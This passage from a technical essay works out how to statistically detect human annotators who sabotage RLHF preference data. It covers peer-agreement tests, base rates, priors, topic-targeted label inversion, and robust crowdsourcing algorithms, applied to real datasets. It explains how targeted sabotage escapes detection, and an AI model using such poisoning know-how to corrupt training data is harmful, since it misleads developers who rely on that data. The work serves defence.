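Subtler faults take many labels to detect, even for an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates for any test that distinguishes a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, say, 80% or 90% of comparisons. On three of four real preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 checked labels to bring that sum down to a reasonable level, using an ideal test with access to how the population would split on every comparison. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

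The cutoff also has to vary with the number of labels a person has given. Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who got one of three tasks wrong with another who got ten of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the second estimate is more reliable. (In the project of 200, neither result would be unusual for an honest annotator, who gets at least ten of 30 gold comparisons wrong about 20% of the time.) Joglekar and colleagues recommend dismissing a worker only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the error rate is above the threshold. With a limit of one false accusation per 1,000, nobody with seven or fewer peer labels can be dismissed under this rule, because an honest person mismatches all seven slightly more often than once in 1,000.

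They tested the rule in a simulation in which new workers had error rates of 10%, 20% or 30% and did 25 tasks in each of 30 rounds. The simulation applied a penalty for keeping poor workers and for dismissing good ones. The cautious rule had a lower total penalty than a plain threshold at most settings. The two rules did about equally well when each used its own best threshold, so the advantage of the cautious rule was that a badly chosen threshold did less harm.

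### When the peers are uncertain too

So far we have assumed that the peers' average reliability θ̄ is known. With random assignment, this assumption makes almost no difference, because we can estimate θ̄ from the project's overall agreement rate, which a single saboteur lowers by only 0.0025.

The number of peer labels needed depends heavily on θ̄, however, because the gap between an honest annotator and a saboteur is fθθ̄, where θ is the honest annotator's reliability. If everybody's skill is 90%, about ten peer labels are enough to catch a full inverter, while at 60% it takes about 3,000. Saboteurs also protect one another by lowering θ̄. If a tenth of the pool inverts every label, catching any one of them takes about 115 peer labels instead of 72, and if a quarter does, about 300. When half the pool inverts, honest annotators and saboteurs both match half of their peer labels.

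Having to estimate the peers' reliability adds more error when an annotator shares comparisons with only a few people. Suppose an annotator's 50 peer labels come from two colleagues, 25 from each, and these two share another 25 comparisons with each other. The organisation then has to use the triangle identity, and errors in all three agreement rates affect the result. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, calculate the total error by multiplying each agreement rate's error by the amount a small change in that rate would move the estimate, and then allowing for correlations between the rates. The correlation between two rates depends on how many comparisons all three people labelled. With two labels per comparison, no comparison is labelled by all three, so the variances add up. For three honest annotators, the total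 variance is 50% larger than it would be with peers of known reliability, and the standard error rises from 0.137 to about 0.168.

For larger groups, they sort an annotator's peers into pairs, make one such estimate from each pair, and give the more precise estimates more weight. In a simulation with seven workers who had done different numbers of tasks, good weights cut the width of a 50% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.05. The width was roughly inversely proportional to the share of tasks each worker did. That share was at least 50% in this experiment, but it is 1% in the project of 200.

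A more serious drawback for finding saboteurs is that their method assumes every annotator's error rate is below one half, so it always takes the positive square root in the triangle identity. An annotator who inverts every label therefore gets an estimated error rate of 25%, the same as an honest one. An organisation looking for sabotage has to check the signs of the agreements first.

The intervals were also least reliable at the high confidence levels required for an accusation. On three real datasets, the share of intervals that contained the worker's measured error rate was reasonably close to the stated confidence level, but it fell short as that level approached 100%. Joglekar and colleagues link this to workers who appeared to be wrong more than half the time, possibly by chance, and propose a remedy. A false-accusation rate of one in 1,000 requires confidence near 100%, so in practice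 an organisation should expect the actual rate to be higher than calculated.

### Testing everybody at once

An organisation rarely has a single suspect, so it may test every annotator. If it tests 200 annotators who are all honest, and the test wrongly flags an honest annotator one time in 1,000, it has an 18% chance of accusing at least one of them. If it runs the test ten times, with fresh labels each time, the chance rises to 86%.

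The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 200 people below 5%, each test may flag at most one honest annotator in 4,000. Catching a full inverter 90% of the time then takes 85 peer labels instead of 72, and would take 122 with 10,000 annotators. The requirement rises slowly because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) gives a similar, more general result. If more than half of n labellers have an error rate of at most ε and the rest have at least 4ε, all the good ones can be identified, with a probability of failure of at most δ, using on the order of (1/ε) ln(n/δ) labels from each. The requirement again grows only logarithmically with the number of people. The theorem would not cover the project of 200, because honest annotators there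 have an error rate of 25%, so a bad one would have to be wrong every time.

For a fixed number of labels, the correction lowers the chance of catching a malicious annotator. With 50 peer labels, the cutoff drops to 18 matches, and the test catches a full inverter 48% of the time.

If there are many bad annotators, an organisation may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of accused people who are innocent. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) applies this approach to pairwise comparisons. In its simulation, 50 of the 150 annotators sometimes chose an item because of its position. With a target of 10%, the actual rate was between 9.7% and 12.6%, depending on how noisy the annotators were. When good annotators made mistakes 10% of the time, the method found nearly all of the 50. If instead there is one saboteur or none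 among 200 annotators, a single false accusation makes up at least half of all accusations, so limiting the false discovery rate hardly differs from trying to make no false accusations.

### Why a low score is not yet an accusation

The probability that a flagged annotator is a saboteur depends partly on how common saboteurs are. If a test flags one in 1,000 honest annotators, a flagged annotator is therefore not necessarily 99.9% likely to be guilty.

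Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 annotators, of whom 1% invert every label, and gives each of them four gold comparisons. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, advise that such questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary ones, so suppose that these do, but that honest annotators are still right only 75% of the time. Some people get all four wrong:

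- Of the 10 inverting annotators, 10 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 3.2 do.
- Of the 990 honest ones, 990 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 3.9 do.

An accusation against somebody with four wrong answers out of four would therefore be right only 45% of the time. An inverting annotator is 81 times as likely as an honest one to produce that result, but honest annotators are 99 times as numerous. With eight wrong answers out of eight, the expected numbers are 1.0 inverting and 0.015 honest annotators, and the accusation is right about 98.5% of the time. But nine of the ten inverting annotators would get at least one of the eight right, so the organisation can't require all eight answers to be wrong.

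A quicker way to calculate this is to start with the odds of 1 to 99, multiply them by 3 for each wrong answer and divide them by 3 for each right one, because an inverting annotator is three times as likely as an honest one to get a gold comparison wrong. Peer labels work the same way with a factor of 5/3, because an inverting annotator disagrees with a peer 62.5% of the time and an honest one 37.5% of the time.

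In the project of 200, suppose that one annotator in 200 inverts every label. An annotator with 20 matches and 30 mismatches has ten more mismatches than matches, so the odds that they are an inverter are (5/3)¹⁰/199, or 0.83. Honest annotators almost never have so few matches, yet this one is still more likely than not to be honest. With 16 matches, the probability of being an inverter is 98%. Among all annotators with 20 or fewer matches, it is 77% on average, but this average includes people far below the cutoff and doesn't apply to someone exactly on it. The average would be 87% if one annotator in 100 were an inverter and 40% if one in 1,000 were.

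Nobody knows how common sabotage is among paid annotators, but a large organisation could estimate it roughly from the number of people it flags. If it tests 1,000 annotators with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 and flags eight, about one of the eight was flagged by chance.

An accusation can be right about an annotator's behaviour and wrong about the motive. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) calls labellers malicious whether they change the correct labels knowingly or because they have misunderstood the task. This makes sense for somebody who only wants to repair the labels, but an employer also needs to know the motive, which the labels don't show. If honest confusion about the buttons were as common as deliberate inversion, the 98.5% above would be the probability that the annotator inverts labels for either reason,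 and the probability of malice would be about 49%.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, used the word "malicious" loosely. It paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label submissions. When agreement on the first two batches was lower than expected, the researchers found that several prolific workers had not read the texts. They flagged as "malicious" everyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time, deleted those workers' labels in the affected batches and had the submissions labelled again. The paper describes these workers as wanting to earn as much as possible for as little effort. Later batches were open only to workers with at least 20 annotations who had agreed with the majority at least half the time. That rule may be sensible for hiring, but it would be a poor test for sabotage in the project of 200. With 20 single peer labels in place of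 majority votes, about 8% of honest annotators would fail it and 18% of full inverters would pass.

Wrongly removing annotators affects the data as well as the people removed. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out annotators with highly inconsistent answers, mean ratings changed by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Letting the prior speak

An organisation can build its expectations about the pool into the estimate itself. Suppose that it describes annotators' accuracies with a Beta(6, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.14. In the calculation, this prior has the same effect as having already seen the annotator get six gold comparisons right and two wrong. After n more, the average of the updated distribution is

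(6 + number right) / (8 + n).

If an annotator gets all four answers wrong, the estimate with the prior is 6/12 = 0.5. Maximum likelihood, which EM computes, uses only the four answers and gives 0. The prior pulls the estimate towards the typical annotator (shrinkage), but has less effect as the annotator gives more answers. With 12 right answers out of 50, the estimates are 0.31 with the prior and 0.24 without it.

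Shrinkage matters most for people who have given few labels. Huang and colleagues used maximum likelihood without such a prior, which helps to explain their very low scores for these people. Bonald and Combes excluded anyone with fewer than ten labels from their real datasets, because none of the algorithms consistently matched the majority vote when those people were included. A prior would let an organisation keep them without fully trusting their scores. The clusters that Imamura and colleagues used serve a similar purpose, and they helped when most workers labelled few tasks, even if a few very active workers raised the average.

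The organisation shouldn't treat the shrunken estimate as conclusive. With only 50 peer labels, the Beta(6, 2) prior would make an annotator who inverts every label look like one who clicks at random.

The shape of the prior also matters. In the example with 1,000 annotators, each annotator's accuracy is either 0.75 or 0.25. After four wrong answers, the probability is 55% that an annotator's accuracy is 0.75 and 45% that it is 0.25, which gives an average of 0.525. This is close to the 0.5 from the Beta prior, even though nobody in the pool has an accuracy near 0.525. The average helps the organisation decide how much weight to give the labels, but to accuse an annotator it needs the probability that they are an inverter. Four answers are too few to show which prior describes the pool better.

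### Sabotage that looks like low skill

All these calculations compare a saboteur with an honest annotator of known skill. But a saboteur who inverts one label in ten has the same accuracy, 0.70, as an honest annotator who is slightly less skilled, so the one-coin model gives every possible set of labels the same probability for both. The 7,200 peer labels in the table would show that either annotator's accuracy is below 0.75, but no number of further labels could distinguish the two by accuracy, even if every comparison had a gold label.

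Skilled saboteurs can invert even more labels without their accuracy looking unusual. An annotator capable of 90% accuracy can invert nearly 19% of their labels and still have an accuracy of 0.75, the same as a typical honest annotator.

The problem affects large amounts of sabotage as well, once one admits that honest annotators differ. Suppose that their accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that saboteurs' skills vary in the same way. To accuse only one honest annotator in 1,000, the organisation then has to leave room for the least skilled as well as the unlucky. The formula gives:

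| Behaviour | Peer labels if all honest annotators are equally good | Peer labels if their accuracies vary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverts every label | 72 | 89 |
| Clicks at random, or inverts half | 290 | 590 |
| Inverts a quarter | 1,160 | No number is enough |
| Inverts a tenth | 7,200 | No number is enough |

With unlimited labels, the cutoff in this example would be an accuracy of about 0.60, and a saboteur of average skill would have to invert more than 31% of labels to fall below it. With the 50 peer labels of the running example, the variation lowers the chance of catching a saboteur who inverts every label from 71% to about 63%. Both percentages use the normal approximation.

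A full inverter stands out because low skill can't explain an accuracy of 0.25. An annotator with no skill would guess and be right half the time. An honest annotator could fall below 0.5 only through bad luck, which more labels can rule out, or a misunderstanding, which the organisation can ask about. Any accuracy between 0.5 and the top of the honest range could come from an honest annotator.

The organisation would need evidence of another kind, such as a pattern in the comparisons the annotator gets wrong. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a method for finding annotators whose answers deviate in any way from the Dawid–Skene model. The method requires more than K² honest annotators with distinct confusion matrices, where K is the number of possible answers, so five are enough for preference labels without ties. But somebody who inverts every label, or a random tenth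 of them, fits the Dawid–Skene model perfectly and so isn't an adversary by that definition. If a saboteur inverts labels at random, the labels reveal only the annotator's accuracy, whereas errors confined to a single topic would also form a pattern that the organisation could look for.

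## What if the malicious annotator does not err at a constant rate?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that an annotator is equally accurate on every comparison. Someone who wanted a model to give bad answers about one subject might mislabel only the comparisons on it. Honest annotators also vary. Ghafouri and colleagues found in two RLHF datasets that annotators' inconsistency is systematic and leans in particular directions, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift with an annotator's state during the work.

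### The estimate becomes an average

Let θᵢ(x) be annotator i's reliability on comparison x. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, show that two annotators' agreement rate then depends on their average error rates and one additional term. In terms of reliability,

Cᵢⱼ = (average of θᵢ) × (average of θⱼ) + Cov(θᵢ, θⱼ).

The covariance is positive if both annotators tend to be more reliable on the same comparisons. It is zero if either is equally reliable on all comparisons. For the two annotators from the first section who toss a coin on the hard half of the comparisons, the covariance is 0.25, so C is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

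If the peers' reliability is constant, the covariance disappears and an annotator's estimated accuracy converges to the average over the comparisons they share with peers. Suppose that a saboteur has an accuracy of 0.75 but inverts every answer on one topic, which makes up 5% of their work. The estimate converges to

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725.

This correctly describes the saboteur's work as a whole, but it would be a very bad prediction if the organisation moved them to a project on that topic alone, where their accuracy would be 0.25.

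### Testing within the topic

This saboteur inverts every answer on one topic, which makes up 5% of their work, so they invert one answer in 20 overall. Detecting that overall rate takes about 28,800 peer labels, but a test restricted to the topic needs only 72. Those 72 accumulate once the annotator's work has about 1,440 peer labels in total, which is one-twentieth of what the overall test needs.

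The saving depends on how well the organisation's category matches the comparisons that the saboteur actually inverts:

| Category tested | Share of the annotator's work | Share inverted within it | Peer labels needed within it | Peer labels needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 5% | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| A category four times too broad | 20% | 25% | 1,160 | 5,800 |
| The exact topic | 5% | 100% | 72 | 1,440 |
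| Half of the topic | 2.5% | 100% | 72 | 2,880 |

A category that is too broad dilutes the signal, and one that is too narrow leaves out useful labels. Even when the category is four times too broad, testing within it takes only a fifth as many labels as the overall test.

Testing within a topic has a more important advantage if honest annotators differ in skill. An overall accuracy of 0.725 is ordinary for an honest annotator, so no number of labels would justify an accusation based on it, but low skill cannot explain an accuracy of 0.25 within a topic. If honest accuracies within the topic have a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, the test needs 89 peer labels on that topic, or about 1,780 across all topics.

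These figures also assume that honest annotators are as good at this topic as at any other. Catching a full inverter takes about 3,000 peer labels within the topic (60,000 in all) if honest annotators are right only 60% of the time on it, but about ten (200 in all) if they are right 90% of the time. The organisation therefore has to estimate the honest match rate separately for each topic. It also has to consider other explanations for a very low score, such as an annotator misreading the guidelines for medical prompts or sincerely disagreeing with the rest of the pool about a political question.

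In the project of 200, an annotator labels only two or three comparisons on such a topic. With three comparisons, an honest annotator would disagree with all three peer labels about 5% of the time and the saboteur only about 24% of the time, so a test within the topic has almost no chance of telling them apart.

### Searching for an unknown topic

If the organisation doesn't know which topic to examine, it can test many, but each extra test is another chance of a false accusation. The Bonferroni correction limits that risk at a moderate cost. Suppose that the organisation wants at most a 5% chance of accusing any innocent person among 200 annotators, and a 90% chance of catching a given full inverter:

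| Topics tested for each annotator | Peer labels needed within the topic | Peer labels needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 113 | 2,260 |
| 1,000 overlapping categories | 149 | 2,980 |

Each topic or category here makes up 5% of the annotator's work. Testing 1,000 categories instead of one raises the number of labels required by only about 75%, so most of those labels would be needed even to test a single category.

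The correction is valid only if the organisation draws up the list of categories before it looks at the mismatches. An honest annotator in the project has about 19 mismatches, and anyone who reads them may well find a theme. If the 50 comparisons fall into 20 topics of two or three each, the average honest annotator will mismatch every peer label in about two topics. If an organisation notices a pattern afterwards, it should treat the pattern as a hypothesis and test it on new labels.

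### Methods for annotators who behave arbitrarily

Another approach is to make no assumption about how a saboteur's errors vary, and to rely on the honest annotators being predictable.

Kleindessner and Awasthi require at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators to follow the one-coin model with an error rate below one half. The rest may be wrong on any comparisons they choose and may collude perfectly. With 200 annotators, the 19,900 pairwise agreement rates alone are too few to determine the unknowns, which are 200 average error rates and 19,900 covariances. But every covariance that involves a one-coin annotator is zero, and with 102 such annotators only one solution is possible. If exactly half the annotators follow the model, there can be two solutions, and Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which the two halves swap roles between them.

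Their algorithm works without a list of the one-coin annotators. It takes three annotators, assumes they follow the one-coin model, and calculates everyone's average error rate and covariances from that assumption. After trying many triples, it keeps the triple for which the required number of annotators have covariances closest to zero. About one random triple in eight consists entirely of one-coin annotators, so 23 random triples have a 95% chance of including at least one such triple.

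*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* limits the number of adversaries around each annotator. Its method, M-MSR, starts with a guess at everybody's reliability. For each annotator it divides the observed Cs by the peers' current estimates, discards up to F of the highest and F of the lowest results, and averages the rest. It repeats this until the estimates settle. If no annotator has more than F adversarial neighbours, the method recovers the honest annotators' reliabilities if and only if the graph is "(2F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. (Each annotator appears in this graph twice, as a row and as a column of the table of Cs. With no adversaries, the condition reduces to the odd-cycle condition from earlier.)

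*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* instead identifies honest annotators by the pattern in their rates of agreement with one another. If K answers are possible, the agreement rates among honest annotators form a table of rank at most K², ignoring the diagonal. With two possible answers, each honest annotator's column is therefore a combination of at most four basic columns. The method removes noise from the table and fills in missing entries, then sorts annotators into two groups according to whose columns are combinations of one another's. It labels the larger group honest or, if the organisation already trusts one annotator, the group containing that annotator. The method allows adversaries to cooperate but assumes they can't see the honest annotators' answers.

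*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes an algorithm that penalizes annotators for disagreeing with each other. In the "soft" version, the annotators on each side of a conflict split a penalty of 1, so those in a small minority each get a larger share. An annotator's score is their average penalty. In the "hard" version, one representative on each side takes the whole penalty, and the algorithm chooses the representatives to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. Jagabathula and colleagues use "adversary" for anyone who doesn't follow the honest annotators' model, including people who are just lazy. In three of their real datasets, about 30%, 17% and 9% of workers gave the same answer to every task.

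Applied to a pool of 200, the methods' requirements are:

| | Adversaries tolerated | What annotators must share | Does it name the adversaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | 98 | Enough comparisons between every two annotators to measure their agreement accurately | It can flag people with nonzero covariances |
| *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* | F among any annotator's neighbours | A (2F + 1)-robust graph and enough comparisons on every edge | No, it protects the inferred answers |
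| *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* | Up to 195 with one trusted annotator, otherwise fewer than 100 | No proven minimum | Yes |
| Jagabathula and colleagues, soft penalty | Fewer than 40, if all of them always pick the first response | Labels per annotator that grow with ln n, in a very large pool | Yes |
| Jagabathula and colleagues, hard penalty | Any number, but the possible damage grows with it | Any pattern of assignments | The theorem limits only the number of wrong answers |

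The figure of 40 follows from their condition for honest annotators with an accuracy of 0.75, two labels per comparison and responses in random order.

### What holds in the project of 200

The project has one saboteur, so it is well within every limit on the number of adversaries. Its annotators also have enough neighbours. For a random graph, M-MSR requires each annotator to have about ln n + 2F ln ln n neighbours, which is about nine when n = 200 and F = 1. Annotators in the project have about 44, which would be enough for F = 11 by the same formula. The formula describes very large graphs, so it is only a rough guide here.

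However, each connected pair of annotators shares far too few comparisons for M-MSR, whose theory assumes enough overlap to make the table of Cs nearly free of noise. M-MSR also begins by taking absolute values, which would make it estimate |θ| as nearly 1 for everybody, as happened with gradient descent.

The guarantee of Kleindessner and Awasthi fails for the same reason. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, their bound on the error in a pair's observed agreement rate is

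β = √(ln(2n²/δ) / (2 × overlap)).

For 200 annotators and δ = 0.05, β is informative only when it falls below 1, which requires a pair to share at least eight comparisons. Every pair would have to share about 2,900 to bring β down to 0.05. The error in the estimated error rates is at most a constant times the fourth root of β, so halving that bound takes 256 times as much overlap. On real data the algorithm needs less overlap, because it uses triples in which each pair shares at least ten comparisons, or at least three if there are none with ten. But the chance that the project contains any triple with three shared comparisons per pair is about 1%.

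*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* leaves theoretical analysis to future work, so its experiments are the only basis for comparison. Its simulations had 60 annotators and 5,000 items, and each annotator labelled each item with probability 0.2. Two annotators therefore shared about 200 items, 800 times the average in the project.

The penalty algorithms can run on this data, but they add little when each comparison has only two labels. Each conflict has one annotator on each side, and both receive a penalty of 1. The soft version averages over conflicts only, so every annotator scores exactly 1. The theorems use a variant that also counts comparisons without conflict, where each of the two agreeing annotators receives a penalty of ½. An annotator's score is then 1 minus half their match rate. The hard version has only one annotator to penalize on each side, so the score is the number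 of mismatches. The variant and the hard version therefore amount to the test in the previous section.

The theorems about these scores give no assurance either. For annotators who always give the same answer, the bound on the share of mistaken classifications includes the term L²r²/(n − 1), which is about 50 in the project, although a share can't exceed 1. The theorem for the hard version covers adversaries who know everybody's labels, as they might on a public review site. It assumes that some honest annotators never make mistakes, but in the project they all do. If none of them did, the theorem would limit one saboteur to changing about 26 of the 5,000 inferred answers. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that adversaries with this much knowledge can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest annotators.

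Protecting the answers without judging individual annotators is easier in principle. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) considers a single question on which at most k experts are adversaries. If adversaries are a small enough share of the experts, the best rule under one common measure of error is to discard the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. This rule needs no overlap between questions, but it needs more than 2k reports on each. With k = 1 and two labels per comparison, nothing would be left to average.

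### A lone saboteur doesn't disturb the agreement rates

More overlap would satisfy most of these requirements, but the methods would still miss the saboteur in the example. If the 199 honest annotators have constant accuracies, every covariance between them and the saboteur is zero. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method would therefore estimate the saboteur's average error rate at 27.5% and detect no deviation from the one-coin model. For M-MSR, the saboteur's row would be as regular as anyone else's. The saboteur's column would also fit the pattern that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses to recognise honest annotators, because only agreement rates between adversaries can break that pattern and the example has just one adversary.

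No algorithm could solve this from the labels alone. If the topic is unrelated to which response is right and to how accurate the peers are, the saboteur's labels have the same distribution as an honest annotator's with an accuracy of 0.725. Knowing every right answer would reveal which comparisons the saboteur got wrong, but not that those comparisons share a topic. The organisation would need information about the comparisons themselves, such as the text of the prompts, to discover that.

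The robust methods are better suited to groups. Suppose two saboteurs invert their answers on the same topic. Each has an average θ of 0.45, so if their errors were unrelated they would agree on about 60.1% of the comparisons they share. They actually agree on 62.5%, because inverting the same answers leaves their agreement unchanged. With the error rates used in the previous section, detecting that difference would take about 8,000 comparisons that both had labelled, even if the organisation knew both averages.

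Experiments also suggest that small amounts of sabotage are difficult to find. In the simulations for *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 30% of annotators colluded on some items and made ordinary mistakes on the others. The paper's method detected them accurately when they corrupted a large share of the items, but when the share was small, it put all the annotators in one group and detected nobody. The tests on real datasets used adversaries who corrupted 50% or 90% of the items, and measured only how many answers the methods inferred correctly.

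M-MSR did well by that measure too. On 16 of 17 real datasets to which the researchers had added corrupted workers, it inferred the answers more accurately than every competing method. It was not always the most accurate on the original datasets. Jagabathula and colleagues found that removing up to ten workers with high penalties raised the accuracy of the inferred answers by 9.8% on average. That is a good reason to discard those workers' labels, but it doesn't establish that any of them was malicious.

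## What do estimates on real, sparsely labelled data look like?

The project of 200 is hypothetical, and some well-known preference datasets have fewer than its two labels per comparison. Where several people judged the same comparisons, developers have mostly reported one agreement rate for the whole pool, which gives some information about the typical annotator but very little about any particular one.

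### How preference datasets distribute their labels

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI collected comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It gave most comparisons to a single labeler, to get through as many as possible, but drew 10–20% of each labeler's comparisons from a shared pool. A labeler who judged 1,000 comparisons therefore overlapped with colleagues on 100 to 200 of them. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), sent 5% of its queries to five labelers each.

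In Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, no two workers labelled the same comparison. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold conversations with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. Each worker judged only replies in their own conversations, so every comparison has one label and the interaction graph has no edges. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. If that share applies to all 162,000 comparisons, they gave about 6,500 labels each on average, but their reliability still can't be estimated from agreement with other workers.

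Bai and colleagues screened workers by how sophisticated and varied their writing was rather than by agreement, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. When researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. In the harmlessness part of the data, workers had to pick the more harmful reply, so a worker who confused this with the helpfulness task would have inverted every label without malice.

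Datasets with several labels on every comparison are scarcer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgements per response and used four datasets. In one, most comparisons had a single labeler, and in another, reward models replaced human annotators. The labels in *TaP* (2025) also come from language models, and humans checked a sample of 300. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has 3,516 human annotations on 1,350 pairs of responses. The table also includes the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used and the data described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

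| Dataset | Comparisons | Labels per comparison | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | At least 64,000 | Mostly 1 | – | 72% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | – | – | About 40 | 72.6% |
| Anthropic's helpful–harmless data (2022) | 162,000 | 1 | About 20 gave 80% of the labels | 63%, with researchers |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 11,824 | Up to 6 | No identifiers | – |
| MultiPref (2025) | 10,461 | 4 | 227 | – |
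| TaP (2025), human check | 300 | – | – | Nearly 80%, with ties |
| PrivacyAlign (2026) | 1,350 | 2.6 on average | – | 78.1% |

MultiPref is the best of these for studying individuals, because it identifies its annotators and has 41,844 annotations, exactly four per comparison. Each annotator has 184 labels on average, with about 550 peer labels, against 50 in the project of 200. Two given annotators still share only about 2.4 comparisons on average. Some people also labelled very little, which the averages don't show, and they matter. According to Huang and colleagues, many open preference datasets don't release annotator identities, which makes it impossible to estimate anybody's reliability even if the labels overlap.

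### From agreement to accuracy

If the annotators in a pool follow the one-coin model and share comparisons at random, their agreement rate A gives a typical reliability θ through θ² = 2A − 1. The last column of this table applies the earlier test for an annotator who inverts every label, with the same error rates.

| Pool | Agreement | θ | Accuracy | Peer labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's workers, if researchers are equally reliable | 63% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 66 |
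| OpenAI's labelers, summaries of news articles | 66.9% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 37 |
| OpenAI's labelers, summaries of Reddit posts | 72% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 20 |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 19 |
| InstructGPT, labelers who made no training data | 77.3% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 11 |

Honest annotators in the project of 200, with an accuracy of 0.75, are thus about as good as Anthropic's workers and worse than OpenAI's labelers. The test needs far fewer peer labels when the peers are more accurate. At 72% agreement, it needs about 85 instead of 290 to catch a random clicker, and about 2,000 instead of 7,200 to catch somebody who inverts a tenth of their labels. Most annotators will still never have 2,000 peer labels.

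The summaries also allow a rough test of the one-coin model. On comparisons with enough labels, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If each labeler and researcher is right with probability 0.83, the model matches the 72% figure. A majority of three labelers is then right 92% of the time and should agree with researchers 78% of the time, very close to the reported 77%. If instead everybody always agreed on 44% of the comparisons and tossed a coin on the rest, single labelers would also agree with researchers 72% of the time, but taking the majority of three would not raise agreement.

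Another result from the same project supports this estimate. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. If every edit was an improvement, that figure measures accuracy directly, and it is close to the 0.83 calculated from agreement. These checks support the estimate for the pool as a whole, but they don't show that any individual labeler's estimate would be right. Accuracy also varied with difficulty. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

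The researchers' labels can't be treated as ground truth either. On one subset, the researchers agreed with labelers 77% of the time and with each other 73% (±4 percentage points). Taken literally, the one-coin formula gives an accuracy of 0.90 for the labelers and 0.84 for the researchers, but the margin is wide enough that the two groups could be equally accurate.

### What else moves the agreement rate

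The conversion works only when annotators choose between two answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers agreed 38% of the time on one task, which would make θ² negative. A rate that low suggests that labelers chose among more than two options, for which 2A − 1 is the wrong formula. Ties cause a milder version of the same problem. *PrivacyAlign* reports a Cohen's κ of 0.606 for its preference labels, where κ is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. Together with the 78.1% agreement rate, this implies that annotators would agree 44% of the time by chance. That figure would be 50% with two equally common answers, so annotators probably had a third answer to choose from.

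When one label is much more common than the other, raw agreement can make annotators look much more reliable than they are. Annotators for PrivacyAlign also marked whether a response left out something it should have included, and they agreed on 75.8% of these labels. The one-coin formula would turn that into an accuracy of 0.86. But annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as having an omission, and two people who marked that share at random would agree 72.4% of the time, so κ is only 0.12. Shuffling the order of the two responses mostly avoids this problem for preference labels.

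Differences of taste lower the estimate. Suppose that 30% of the Reddit comparisons had no better summary and people's tastes split evenly on them. Agreement on those would be 50%, so agreement on the rest would have to be 81% to give the overall rate of 72%. The labelers' accuracy where a right answer exists would then be 0.90 instead of 0.83. If 17% of people sincerely preferred the other response on every comparison, the pool would agree as often as one in which everybody makes mistakes 17% of the time.

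Asking the same person twice helps separate taste from noise, since a settled taste should give the same answer again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. If errors are independent, this means about one answer in five differs from the person's settled preference, and two people with identical tastes would agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a switch to "about the same" presumably counted as a change. People who had called one response much better repeated their choice 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for those who had called it slightly better. These percentages match 34 of 46 comparisons and 17 of 29, so the difference could easily be chance.

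A repeat test measures only consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else. Such an annotator would get a low θ without being careless.

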